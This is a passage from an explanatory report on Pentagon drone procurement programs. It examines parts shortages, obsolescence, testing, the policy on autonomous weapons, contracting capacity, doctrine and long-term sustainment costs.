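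Reed asked in March whether the Pentagon was building real capacity or "creating demand that will outstrip supply". So far it has done both, partly on purpose, since the program's officials knew about the shortage and expected large orders to persuade parts makers to expand. In August the Pentagon also conditionally backed the drone company PDW's $820 million expansion of parts production, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. Metz told Reuters that going from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than growing from there. That is plausible, but the second-round deliveries will test it better than the first.

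Ukrainian companies could fill some of the gap sooner. About half of the 17 companies invited to the program's next competition, for drones that drop bombs, were Ukrainian. The Pentagon postponed the competition from October to November, citing slow American visas. The companies also described delays from Ukrainian export controls and shipping. Two of them, General Cherry and F-Drones, have announced plans to manufacture in New Hampshire and Ohio, which would avoid the shipping delays but not the shortage of parts.

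Capacity is also a question for DAWG's larger weapons, and there is less evidence to answer it. AeroVironment, which made Switchblades in single digits before Replicator, wants to build 400 a month by 2027. At roughly $100,000 each, a full year at that rate would cost $480 million. DAWG's purchasing money would average $3.4 billion a year over five years, enough to buy the output of seven such production lines. The Army has had some success with launched effects, which are drones that troops can send out from aircraft or vehicles. Defense Daily reported that the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 of them to 11 divisions and three other units by late November 2026, but a budget of DAWG's size would require far more.

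### Would the drones go out of date?

Russian and Ukrainian forces keep finding new ways to stop each other's drones, so a drone's software and parts can need updates within weeks. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told AviationPros that drones are uniquely difficult to buy because militaries want huge numbers of something that is still changing rapidly. GAO warned in 2025 that the Pentagon's usual process, which sets requirements years in advance, can deliver a weapon that is already obsolete.

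The Pentagon's answer is to buy in smaller steps, as Drone Dominance does with its repeated competitions. DAWG also insists on open architecture, which could help because a unit might replace an outdated radio and keep the rest of the drone. But some critics worry that the extra paperwork would favor large contractors over the small companies with the newest ideas, Raheja writes in *$55 Billion for Autonomous Warfare*.

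Buying in steps works only if the drones arrive on time. Most first-round winners were still delivering drones in mid-September, when the Pentagon chose the second-round winners. So troops were receiving first-round designs while the Pentagon was ordering newer ones that it had tested at longer range, after dark and against electronic warfare.

Small drones may not have time to become obsolete, since Metz expects units to use up most of them in training within months. The risk is greater for DAWG's larger drones, because those meant for a war in the Pacific could sit in storage for years. New software might help them recognize a new type of launcher, but could not always fix a radio that China had learned to jam. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by storing fewer drones and paying factories to stay ready to make more, but the new drones might arrive too late for the first weeks of a war.

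Fielding weapons faster can also mean testing them less. GAO found that the push for speed could outpace the independent office that checks whether weapons work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) adds that some of the Pentagon's fast-track programs were delayed because they started with immature technology. That is a reason to buy proven drones in quantity first and to be more patient with the unproven software for controlling large groups of them.

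The rules for autonomous weapons may need to change too. On May 19, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". She asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, if the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up with DAWG's growth. In the exchange quoted by The Cipher Brief, Michael did not say whether it had, but agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He pointed to lessons from Iran and to weapons with different levels of risk, such as mine hunters and missile interceptors in space, and expected the rules to change more often. Senator Elissa Slotkin argued that Congress should help set the limits, Military Times reported. If the Pentagon buys weapons before finishing the review the White House ordered, it may have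 to modify the weapons or restrict their use.

### Can a small office manage it?

To commit $53.6 billion over five years, DAWG would have to sign contracts worth about $43 million every working day, or about its entire 2026 budget every week. A Defense One commentary argues that DAWG has too few contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to commit such a sum in one year.

An unnamed defense analyst in Raheja's article predicted that Congress would approve nearly the full request, but that DAWG would commit less than 60% of it in fiscal 2027. Congress has not approved that much. DAWG could commit well under 60% of the request and still be on time, since 60% would be almost $33 billion and even the faster, two-year schedule would require only $26.8 billion a year.

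DAWG would also have help from the services. The Army, for example, has told its acquisition chief to prioritize fielding several types of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including robots that clear minefields and boats that carry supplies.

Spreading the work also causes problems. Since 2021, the law has required the Navy to put an executive who already runs other programs in charge of buying autonomous systems. The first, a rear admiral, was also responsible for two classes of warship. GAO advised Congress to end the requirement, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. DAWG's director also has two jobs, but both involve drones, so they should compete less for the director's attention.

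Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, told AviationPros that bureaucracy and a lack of money held Replicator back. A bigger budget would directly solve only the lack of money. Larger sums also do not always buy more drones. More than $850 million passed through the Army's online drone marketplace, which opened in March 2026, but the Army bought only 450 small drones there.

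David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan worry more about how troops would use the weapons. They say less than 2% of DAWG's money would go to doctrine (deciding how to fight with drones) and integration (fitting them into the force). According to Raheja's summary, they also say the military has no joint doctrine for large groups of autonomous weapons that must keep operating after losing contact with their commander.

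The 2% figure, about $1 billion, is hard to check because the budget's $4.3 billion for force generation and $4.5 billion for software could each pay for some of this work. But their concern does not depend on the exact share. Writing doctrine costs much less than buying drones, and a larger budget can't replace the exercises needed to find out what works.

Senators have proposed using DAWG's budget to get more information from the Pentagon. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 837 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill would limit the group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel money, until the department submits reports that earlier defense acts required. This would give Congress leverage over a secretive program, but it could also delay drone contracts because another part of the Pentagon hadn't submitted a report.

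### What happens when the money runs out?

In *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2024), the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified unclear demand as one of the main problems for makers of uncrewed systems. A large one-time order solves that problem only until the manufacturer fills it. Senator Roger Wicker, who supports the spending, said in March that steady orders had to continue "for quite a few years".

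Drone Dominance will face this problem first, because it also depends on one-time money, from the 2025 reconciliation law. Its final competition is due to end in the fall of 2027. Some of the companies in the program already have other customers. Neros won an Army contract in June worth up to $500 million, and Perennial has a $500 million contract with JIATF-401. A company without such a contract may have to shrink just as it learns to produce in bulk.

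Private investors could help keep factories open. They put more than $60 billion into over 220 American companies between January 2025 and September 2026, according to the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an industry group. That is more than DAWG's request, although it includes money for space technology and other products that DAWG might never buy. Investors will also want lasting orders. A representative of Grim Tech, a Ukrainian company in the bomber competition, told the Kyiv Independent that the company had found reliable American partners but was still hesitating over the cost of setting up in the United States.

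Investors won't pay to train soldiers, however. Training on the scale Metz recommends could use up 300,000 small drones a year, and replacing them at the target price of $3,000 each would cost $900 million. That is nearly as much as the $1 billion DAWG requested in annual funding for all its work. Drone Dominance now buys these drones, so the services might have to pay instead of DAWG, but they would need to fit the cost into their own annual budgets.

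The services will have to pay for people as well. The Army has ordered its personnel office to add drone and robotics specialists to every unit that could use them. Those soldiers will need salaries and training for as long as the positions exist, whatever happens to DAWG's budget.

Boats, ground robots and surveillance drones return from missions and will need repairs. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the defense policy bill would require the Pentagon to write a strategy for sustaining small drones. The Pentagon plans to scale back DAWG's spending after the first years, but some yearly cost would remain after the five years. If the annual budget had not grown enough by then to cover it, commanders would have to train with fewer drones, leave broken ones unrepaired, or draw on the stock saved for a war.
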